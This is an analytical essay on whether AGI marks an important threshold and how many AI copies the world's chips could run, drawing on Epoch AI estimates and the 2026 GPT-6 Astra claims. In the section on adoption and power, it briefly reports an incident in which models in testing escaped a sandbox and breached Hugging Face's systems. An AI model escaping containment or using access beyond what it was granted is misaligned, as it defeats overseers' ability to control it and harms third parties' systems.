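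People take much longer to produce than copies of an AI. Sotala counts nine months of pregnancy and then close to two or three decades, depending on the job, before the new person can do productive work. He cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising a child to 18 in the United States. Training the first AI specialist may well cost more than educating a person, but a second copy costs only the hardware to run it. A second human expert takes as long to raise and educate as the first.

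### Many professions in one system

Everything so far would be true even of an AI no more versatile than a single analyst, but one AI model would probably have the skills of many professions. Keep the Future Human compares full AGI to ten outstanding people in one and gives the example of a research hospital. Full AGI could analyse all the patient data, keep up with every new medical paper, suggest diagnoses, manage clinical trials and plan the staff rota, all at the level of the hospital's top specialists. It could also do this for several hospitals at once.

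Combining these skills in one system saves salaries and also the time specialists spend explaining their fields to each other. A doctor who suspects that a drug is harming certain patients may need a statistician to check, and each has to learn enough of the other's field to understand the answer. A system with expertise in both fields can check by itself, and may find a connection that neither specialist would have thought to look for.

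Facts take little space to store. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that Llama-7B, a small language model, already stores more information about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has. He expects complex skills and tacit knowledge to take up more space, so copies of an AI would share most of their facts but specialise in different skills. He thinks a company could sensibly give its copies the equivalent of "PhDs in every relevant field", because it could spread the cost of training over thousands of them.

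The case for breadth is weaker than the case for copying. An AI can be copied because it is software, but it could in principle equal one person and know only one trade. Deep expertise in every field might require a much larger model, and the system would also have to recognise which of its specialities a problem requires. But it could exceed a person without being outstanding at everything, since very few people are even competent in medicine, contract law and chip design together.

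### Organisations of people

A company can work on a thousand tasks at once and practise fifty professions, neither of which a person can do. Sotala reports a similar objection that Bach made in 2010. Bach argued that corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AGI would make them even more powerful without making a qualitative difference.

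One reply is that organisations of people are slow to grow and keep losing what they know. A bank that wants a thousand more analysts has to find, hire and train them, and some will leave after a year or two, taking whatever they never wrote down. A company also can't copy itself. Dwarkesh quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why exceptional corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answers that they are made of people, who aren't "easily copied widgets". A company made of AI could copy an entire team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

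People also communicate slowly. In *R255*, a set of teaching notes, the Cambridge professor of machine learning Neil Lawrence estimates that an English word carries about 12 bits of information, where one bit is what you learn from a coin toss. Someone speaking at 160 words a minute therefore conveys about 2,000 bits a minute, while computers exchange billions. An analyst speaking at 160 words a minute would need more than ten hours to read a 100,000-word case file to a colleague. The head of a large company has no time for this and relies on summaries, which leave most things out. Sotala adds that organisations become less efficient as they grow, and that small groups inside them can divert them from their original goals.

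These replies don't completely refute Bach. Much of what they describe is the same sort of power, acquired faster and with less waste, which he had already granted. They also rest partly on forecasts, and Dwarkesh gives only a 25% chance that his essay roughly describes how companies of AGIs will work. But exact copying and restoring do seem new in kind, since no organisation can return to last Friday's state with everyone's memory intact.

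The objection doesn't undermine the original conclusion, because that conclusion compares an AI with a person. But it does prevent a quick inference from that conclusion to superintelligence, at least as Genewein and colleagues define it, since a superintelligence must also outperform large organisations.

### Narrow bandwidth and deep abstractions

Lawrence agrees that people communicate far more slowly than machines, but he thinks that this may be what made human thought so sophisticated. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, compares how much a mind computes with how much it can pass on:

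embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

He estimates that simulating a human brain would take about 10^18 operations a second, and that a person can communicate about 100 bits a second. This gives an embodiment factor of about 10^16. A desktop computer of the time performed about 10^10 operations a second and could send 10^9 bits, so its factor was about 10. At these rates, a person would need around 300 million years to communicate one bit for every operation in one second of thought, while the computer would need ten seconds to do the same for one second of its own operations.

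The numbers are very rough, because nobody knows how much computation the brain does, but the difference is enormous regardless. In a July talk, Lawrence (2026) gave five billion years for a person and 20 minutes for a computer.

Lawrence argues that people have to build detailed models of the world and of each other because they can share so little of what they think. In his example, a man comes home to find his partner sitting in silence. He already knows that her mother is seriously ill, and he goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises he has understood that her mother is dead. They understand each other very well even though almost no information has passed between them.

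Computers can send each other the data, so they may never need such models, or the layers of abstraction that let people plan and explain with only a few words. If so, the first advantage in the table would also be a handicap, because a system that can take in everything has less need to work out what matters.

Lawrence was writing before large language models. His examples were systems that predicted whether someone would click on an advert or whose face was in a photograph, and he expected them to fail in unfamiliar circumstances. According to Ethics Unwrapped, his later book *The Atomic Human* calls generative AI systems "human-analogue machines" and describes them as the first glimpses of a more flexible intelligence. He still describes their techniques as a mix of statistics and advanced computation. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give models at least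 some ability to reason with human abstractions, but they consider it unclear whether this is enough.

Even if Lawrence is right, his objection is mainly about whether AI can reach human level at all. The argument about copying assumes a system that already equals a person as a single copy, and such a system would have the extra powers however it acquired its abstractions. The argument is harder to make for an AI that equals people at familiar work but can't get past the abstraction barrier, because a thousand copies of it might all get stuck at the same point.

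Engineers could also recreate the communication bottleneck on purpose. Dwarkesh expects AI workers to exchange their internal states directly, with almost no misunderstandings. But he suggests that companies may want them to keep communicating in discrete symbols, as people do with words, because having to compress information could force the AIs to turn it into insight.

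## The view that AGI marks no important line

Some researchers think it doesn't matter when AI reaches human level, though for very different reasons. If they are right, it isn't important whether AGI comes long before superintelligence or exceeds people from its first day. In 2026, several prominent people announced that AGI had already arrived, which tested this view.

### Adoption and power

In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because an explosion left no doubt that it worked, and because it had an immediate impact on the war. They think no level of AI capability has special significance, so they expect that nobody will be able to tell when a company has reached AGI, and that reaching it will have no sudden effects.

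Their main reason is that a technology changes the economy only when people adopt it. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread, because companies had to develop useful products, train workers and reorganise, and societies had to adapt their laws. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable because it lasted for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor made this case at length in an earlier paper, *AI as Normal Technology*. Even if the bank had its ten thousand forecasts tomorrow, it would still have to find out which to trust, persuade clients to pay for them and settle who is responsible for a bad one.

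Workers also adapt to AI. When AI makes forecasts cheap, forecasts lose much of their value, and analysts move to work that AI can't do yet. As a result, what counts as "most economically valuable work", the standard in OpenAI's charter, keeps changing. Meeting the standard also depends on what people let AI do. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which Narayanan and Kapoor think they shouldn't and won't.

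They also see problems with the other kinds of definition. Researchers can't easily observe whether a system reasons or understands as people do, and relying on test scores instead will lead developers to build systems that pass the tests but aren't very useful. They conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect.

Their other main argument separates capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, while power is its ability to change its surroundings. Proving a theorem takes capability, but ordering laboratory supplies also takes an account with the supplier, which someone has to provide. The bank's program might be superb at picking shares but unable to buy any. So Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a critical level of capability beyond which people can't stay in control.

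The evidence since then is mixed. In 2025, proponents of this view could point out that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, which suggested that each field would need its own painstaking product work. In September 2026, OpenAI showed its new model booking a tennis court while it handled other jobs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that AI which can operate ordinary software is "almost this universal connector". If so, companies no longer need to build a special link to every program, which removes one cause of slow adoption. Other causes remain, such as the need to retrain workers and change laws.

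The argument about power is harder to reconcile with an incident that, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July. Models in testing had escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They gained power that OpenAI had chosen not to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a better sandbox would have contained them, so the environment was still the deciding factor. But a more capable model needs a stronger sandbox, so capability and power are less independent than their argument requires.

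Copying also gives a reason to doubt that adoption would be slow everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor are very sceptical of AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers, and an existing bank would have to reorganise around them. A new firm staffed mostly by copies of an AI would have much less to reorganise, and once its methods worked, it could copy the whole firm. It would still need customers and a licence. Adoption might therefore be slow in most of the economy but fast wherever such a firm was free to compete.

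They expect AI that improves itself to hit bottlenecks, such as computing costs and the slow collection of real-world data. They admit they could be wrong, and they want early-warning systems for self-improvement. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this risk, since AGI and self-improvement could each arrive without the other. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 fits this point, because METR could measure it without deciding whether any model was AGI.

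### A term that suits its users

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender object to the term itself, calling it a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that its definitions mostly suit the finances of the companies that claim to be building it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said he had no short definition. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

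Hanna and Bender think this vagueness is useful to the industry. If governments believe that a machine that solves everything is on its way, they have a reason to pay for data centres and hold back regulation. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has suggested that we needn't worry about the emissions of AI systems, because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender recommend asking anyone who promises or warns of AGI which social or political problems they want to hide.

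The Microsoft agreement also shows that declaring AGI could have consequences. The programmer Simon Willison quotes terms under which Microsoft kept certain exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and an independent panel had to verify any declaration by OpenAI. The agreement is an exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that such a declaration would mean nothing for businesses, but only because the two companies had written the consequences into a contract. By September 2026, Stratechery's interviewer believed the clause was gone.

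But people can have selfish reasons for saying something true, so Hanna and Bender's criticism works better against the word than against the technology. They describe chatbots as good at one thing, predicting words from other words. That is hard to reconcile with a model that, according to OpenAI, can lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return.

### Whether people are general

A more philosophical objection is that people aren't general intelligences either. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued this in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021) and concluded that AGI and human-level AI are different things. In his view, people are good at the kinds of task that human life presents, and a general system could handle many others. If he is right, an AI that matches people at everything they do has reached human level but isn't general.

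Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, defended a similar view in late 2025 with a counting argument. Suppose that the optic nerve has a million fibres, each either on or off. A simple visual task, such as deciding whether a picture contains a cat, then assigns "yes" or "no" to every pattern of a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 patterns, so the number of possible tasks is

2^(2^1,000,000)

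A brain with 10^14 connections, each storing 32 bits, has about 3.2 × 10^15 bits of storage, so it can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) states and learn at most that many tasks. That exponent has 16 digits. The number of possible tasks, written as a power of two, has an exponent with 301,030 digits, so people can learn only a vanishingly small share of them.

LeCun's arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those tasks are random lists of answers with no pattern. No computer of realistic size could store them either, and nobody would want it to. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Nothing will ever be general by LeCun's standard, so that standard can't help tell one AI from another.

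Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubts that intelligence is a single quantity. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he distinguishes the ability to learn from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for already performing well. AI developers can separate the two, for example by training a model and then running it with its weights fixed, so it no longer learns. Drexler also expects many specialised AI services to cover most tasks together. A bank that used one system for forecasts, another for contracts and a third for programming might have everything it wanted from AGI, even if none of those systems met the definition.

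If there are several scales, "human level" is a different point on each, and a system can pass some of these points years before others. This is a serious problem for AGI as a threshold but much less of one for superintelligence, since a system that far exceeds people on virtually every scale is ahead of them however anyone combines the scores. The objection doesn't affect the argument from copying, because an AI that can do one analyst's job can be copied to do ten thousand analysts' jobs, whether or not it is "general".

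### The claims of 2026

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that human-level AI already exists. The four are a philosopher, a linguist and two specialists in data and computing. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They assume that people have general intelligence. They call the opposite view coherent and interesting, but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. They also criticise sceptics who respond to each success by predicting that AI will fail at the next step.

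The *Nature* argument relies on what AI systems can do, which is also how people judge each other's intelligence. A critic can reply that behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine trained on human writing, because the machine may produce the same answers as a person in a very different way. If the argument is right, though, AGI has already arrived, and there is no agreed date for its arrival.

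When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. But he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He told Stratechery that the previous model, Astra or the next one might be the one that crosses most people's threshold. He added that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

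Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious, writing on X three days later that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. OpenAI's official account did not use the term "AGI". ARC Prize, on whose test of learning in unfamiliar environments Astra had achieved one of its best results, said it was not claiming AGI. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

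Huang had made a similar claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could start a technology company and build it into one worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) calls this an unusual test of AGI, and Huang didn't mention it in September. He had also called the AGI milestone senseless on an earnings call, according to TechSpot (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" only days before the launch (AInauten, *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*). So some of the people with most to gain from the word had dismissed it shortly before they or their colleagues used it, roughly as Hanna and Bender would expect.

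The most systematic response came a week after the launch. In AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a research society set out to compare Astra with the tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed over the years. It noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition or a test. The candidates included:

- Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass as a person in conversation
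- the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home
- the Employment Test, in which it has to do the jobs that people do for pay
- ten varied tasks that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed, of which a system should complete at least eight

Astra's published results were impressive but covered only part of this. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and a language model can't take the Coffee Test without a robot body. The Society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

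It also raised a problem about what to count. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The Society warned that Astra cannot necessarily do what several systems have achieved. The bank example raises the same difficulty, but with copies instead of different models.

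Financial markets provide a rough check on the claim that AGI would have sudden effects. The economist Basil Halperin, interviewed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), suggests looking at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. His rule of thumb is that each percentage point of extra economic growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors expected AI to raise growth by ten points, real rates should be near 10%. They had risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's launch added very little.

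Halperin also cited work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields on average fell slightly around major model releases. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, but the evidence is indirect because interest rates reflect what investors expect, and investors may be wrong or may have expected a better model. Halperin didn't think AGI had arrived, so the small market reaction didn't surprise him.

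### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Trump had first polled his social media followers, and 65% of the more than 50,000 votes favored this name over "superior intelligence".

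*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the new term, "superintelligence", covers whatever US law already classes as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. A spam filter probably qualifies. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress.

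Agencies have mostly complied, though Giella found both terms on government websites. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would use the new term only for a frontier model close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

The order is poor evidence that superintelligence marks no important line. It changed nobody's mind about what AI can do, and Lieu could complain about the new usage only because the word already meant something more demanding. The order is better evidence for Hanna and Bender's point that these words serve the interests of the people who use them. The new usage could also cause practical trouble, since Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence, which would cover spam filters if the word were used as it is in the order.

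### Whether a disputed arrival can be a milestone

The events of September seem to support Narayanan and Kapoor. They had predicted that companies would have strong incentives to declare some system AGI, and that people would not recognize AGI when they saw it, whereas the explosion of the first atomic bomb was obvious.

But much of the dispute was over definitions. Huang and Marcus had access to the same published results, and might have agreed about nearly all of them while disagreeing about whether to call Astra AGI. Their dispute shows that they had no shared threshold for AGI, but it doesn't show whether reaching AGI makes an important difference.

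Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, explains the confusion differently. He replies that a destination looks vague up close, and that this doesn't show it was never a place. From a plane, an island's coast looks like a clean line, but someone wading ashore can't say exactly where the sea stops. On this account, people should expect quarrels like those of 2026 as AI gets close to human level.

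Irving's reply explains only some of the vagueness. Gubrud's and Goertzel's meanings of AGI already differed around 2001, when no system was close to meeting either. The difference did no harm until AI satisfied some definitions and not others, and people had to say which one they meant. The reply could also be used to excuse almost any amount of confusion, so it can't by itself show that AGI is a real destination.

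Unclear edges are not by themselves a reason to dismiss AGI. A vague boundary can still separate very different things, which is why Genewein and colleagues left their own thresholds inexact. Where people need an exact line they can choose one, as countries do with the voting age, even though people mature gradually.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the many definitions of AGI "a symptom, not the disease". They claim that nothing changes suddenly near the boundary, wherever anyone draws it. To refute them, someone would have to find an effect that arrives quickly once AI reaches roughly human level. The obvious candidates are cheap copying of AI systems and AI that speeds up AI research.

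A threshold narrower than AGI has already affected a model's release. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release for more safety tests and limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI could do this without deciding whether Astra was AGI. But how much a model does also depends on how many copies are running, which a capability rating doesn't measure.

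## How many copies could run, and how fast

A developer that has just trained a human-level AI will already have enough hardware to run many copies of it, because training takes an enormous amount of computation and the same chips can then run the finished model. If this argument, known as the compute-overhang argument, is right, the number of AI workers could jump from none to a great many within days.

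AI models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they train on trillions of them. Each token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic in training as in the finished model, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose a model trains on 20 trillion tokens, and one copy then writes 35 tokens a second without a break, or about 1.1 billion a year. Training the model took as much computation as running about 54,000 such copies for a year. The number of copies is the same for a bigger model trained on the same data, because size increases the computation for training and for running the model in the same proportion.

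The general formula is

copies for one year = training computation / (computation per second per copy × seconds in a year)

A year has about 31.6 million seconds. If training took only three months, the same chips could do four times as much work in a full year, so they could run four times as many copies as the formula gives.

### Estimates with old and new inputs

Holden Karnofsky made a well-known estimate in the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 per second. With as much computation as training took, the developer could run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 320 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population.

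Karnofsky took both inputs from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, but didn't use its central estimate for either. He assumed a running cost about ten times lower than that estimate, and a training run about ten times larger than the report expected anyone to be able to afford by 2036. Undoing both changes would leave about three million copies. He notes that using all of the report's central assumptions gives more copies than his own, but also a later date for human-level AI.

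The amount of computation each copy needs is especially uncertain because modern models often reason at length. A model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, or try several solutions at once and keep the best. If a copy needs ten times as much computation to work as fast as a person, the same hardware can run only a tenth as many copies.

Current models provide real inputs for the same calculation. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes Kimi K2.6, a model that anyone can download. It has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight. Running it at 35 tokens a second therefore takes about 2.2 × 10^12 operations a second.

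| Inputs | Copies for one year | If each copy needs 10 times more | If each needs 100 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's, from 2022 | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |
| Grok 4's training, Kimi's running cost | 7 million | 700,000 | 70,000 |

The second row is a high estimate because it combines one of the largest training runs with a fairly small model. It also counts only the tokens each copy writes, not the ones it reads. Epoch AI assumes that an AI agent writing software typically reads 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. If the agent can't reuse any of what it has already processed, it needs about 26 times as much arithmetic as for the writing alone, which reduces the 7 million copies to about 270,000.

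The result is also a poor guide to what happens after the first few months, because the developer could rent more hardware, and Karnofsky points out that the copies could earn the money for it. *Counting AGIs*, a survey of such estimates, describes how AGI's effect on the world depends on the cost per copy. If AGI is so expensive that only a few copies can run, the world is virtually unchanged at first. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce.

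### What the world's chips could run

A second way to estimate the number of copies is to start from all the AI chips that manufacturers can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) calculated the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027. This is the fast memory attached to AI chips, and its supply limits how many chips anyone can build. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents that one chip can run at once.

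They found that these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable models of October 2026. Working nonstop, the agents would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent would work 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so the range corresponds to roughly 33 million to 170 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

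This estimate counts hours of work regardless of quality, and the models of October 2026 can't do everything those employees do. Estimates of this kind are also very uncertain. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gave an estimate of about 7 million digital workers for the tasks AI could then do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

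An AI agent that keeps a whole case file in its context window needs far more hardware than one that answers short questions, so the number of copies that could run depends heavily on the task. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The estimate was 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, and 500 million with 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for about 570 million copies with the shorter input and 14 million with the longer one.

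Li reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in one year, while the chips' raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The two rates differ because an agent's speed also depends on how quickly chips can read their memory and exchange data. Li (2026) includes both in a new index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. At 4.6-fold growth a year, capacity would double about every five and a half months, but Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

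### Ten billion times in a decade

Genewein and colleagues project effective compute ten years ahead by multiplying three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for software efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. If that growth continued for ten years, effective compute would increase by a factor of 10^10, so an owner who can run one copy today could then run ten billion, more than there are people.

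They also calculate that if spending stopped growing, better chips and software would still cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold every year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten. Almost anyone could then afford a project like OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem.

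Spending is the least secure of the three factors. Companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Five more years of growth at 2.5 times a year would bring that to almost $100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output. Spending could keep growing that fast only if AI made the economy grow at an unprecedented rate.

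Growth has already slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. The 2.5 figure includes both better chips and higher spending, for which Genewein and colleagues' factors give a combined 3.75. If we use 2.5 instead, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year and about 560-million-fold in a decade, which is still huge but 18 times less than ten billion.

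The software factor is uncertain in both directions. Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 6, a difference that compounds to about a thousandfold over ten years. Researchers don't yet have a decade of data on inference efficiency. Prices for users have fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year in the studies that Genewein and colleagues cite, but competition between companies accounts for some of that. The hardware factor is the most certain, because computing power per dollar has risen at about that rate for six decades.

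### The speed of a single copy

Epoch AI found that users of the leading models typically get between 30 and 60 tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second, a copy writes about 1,600 English words a minute. A person types perhaps 40 words a minute and reads about 240, so the copy writes about 40 times as fast as a person types and more than six times as fast as a person reads. It reads even faster than it writes, because it can process all the tokens of a document in parallel but has to write one token at a time, since each depends on the ones before.

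The hardware has to read the model's weights from memory for every token the model writes. Kimi's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 Nvidia chips can in theory read them all in just under a thousandth of a second, which would allow about 1,150 tokens a second. Epoch AI compared its calculations with real tests and found that chips reached only about 30% of their maximum memory speed and lost another five thousandths of a second on each token. Those delays lower the limit to about 125 tokens a second. A common technique raises it by having a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them all at once.

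Operators can run more copies if they accept a lower speed for each one. Once the rack has fetched the weights, it can use them to write the next token for hundreds of copies at once. In Epoch AI's simplified model, with 8,000 tokens of input, each extra copy raises the rack's total output until there are about 870. After that, extra copies only slow the others down. With 25,000 tokens of input, the limit is about 130 copies. A bank that needs forecasts quickly could run fewer analysts and get each forecast sooner.

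Larger models may run more slowly because they have more weights to fetch. Spreading a model over more chips lets the chips fetch its weights in parallel, but they then spend more time exchanging data. A human-level AI that needed a much larger model might therefore think more slowly than the models of 2026, at least on the same hardware.

Chipmakers are trying to remove this bottleneck. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced plans to combine their systems, with Nvidia's chips processing the input and Cerebras's generating the output. Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate, with very fast memory built in. The companies hadn't yet published test results, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026).

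Faster chips speed up whatever a copy does by itself, including its reasoning. At 35 tokens a second, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a short answer takes almost five minutes, and a person might have answered sooner. But faster chips don't shorten the wait for anything outside the model. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a future AI that takes in information and acts 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, though the physical world or the software it works with may slow it down.

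Ordinary office software already limits how fast AI can work. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a March 2026 blog post, assumes that AI produces text and code 10 to 100 times as fast as people, but finds it no faster when it has to click through menus and wait for windows to load. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, the best agent at the time completed about as many tasks as people did, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. A copy working as an analyst might write its report in a minute and then spend an hour entering the figures into the bank's old accounting program.

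### Limits on numbers

Memory limits the number of copies because its supply restricts how many chips manufacturers can build, and because each copy needs some for its own context. On Epoch AI's figures for Kimi, a context of 8,000 tokens takes up about 280 megabytes, so one of 128,000 takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* explains that operators can move some of this context to cheaper, slower memory, but that copies will stand idle unless operators move it efficiently.

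Chips also need electricity and data centres. In January 2026, the world's AI chips had a combined capacity equal to 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Building a gigawatt data centre takes about two years. Better chips ease the power limit by running more agents per megawatt. Nvidia says its GB300 system ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 in a test by Artificial Analysis.

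Even with enough hardware, somebody has to pay to run the copies. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million tokens written, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second all year would cost about $4,400 with Kimi and $33,000 with GPT-5.5, plus the cost of everything it reads. Either is cheap compared with a financial analyst. But a million copies of GPT-5.5 would cost $33 billion a year, and their owner would need a million jobs for them worth at least that much in total.

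Li and Bye think demand may not keep up. Even if only 20% of the computing power did paid work, keeping that share busy at current prices would require $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion in annual revenue. The leading developers would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if their revenue kept growing fivefold each year. Prices could fall enough to keep the chips in use, or many chips could sit idle.

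Copies also compete with other uses of the same chips. AI developers divide their hardware between research, training and inference, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the split at five leading companies. This competition weakens the overhang argument, because a company that has just finished training one model will probably want most of its chips for the next. It might use more of them to run copies if the copies could do its research, but their experiments would need chips too.

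The best models may also stay expensive while older ones become almost free. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. It expected the price of large models to rise and everyday users to switch to smaller ones. Genewein and colleagues think that more advanced AI might need much more computation, and that people may have to use it when they face an opponent. A company defending its network against attackers who have the newest model can't rely on a thousand cheap copies of last year's model.

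## Whether many copies achieve more than one

A bank with ten thousand companies to value can make full use of ten thousand copies of its AI analyst, because each copy can value a company independently. It's less clear what the bank gains if all the copies work on one problem. The gain depends heavily on the kind of problem, as three short calculations show.

### Searching, voting and waiting

Many copies can achieve more than one when an answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of finding a hidden flaw in a company's accounts, the attempts are independent, and a checker can confirm a flaw once a copy points to it. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With 10,000 attempts, it is over 99.99%. But more copies help little if each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. If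 each has a one-in-a-billion chance, 10,000 attempts together have only about a one-in-100,000 chance.

Other questions have no checker. Nobody can look up whether a shipping line will go bankrupt next year, so the bank might let its copies vote. Voting works best when the voters' errors are independent and tend to cancel out, but copies with the same weights will often make the same mistake. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 gives the number of independent opinions that N correlated ones are worth:

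N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

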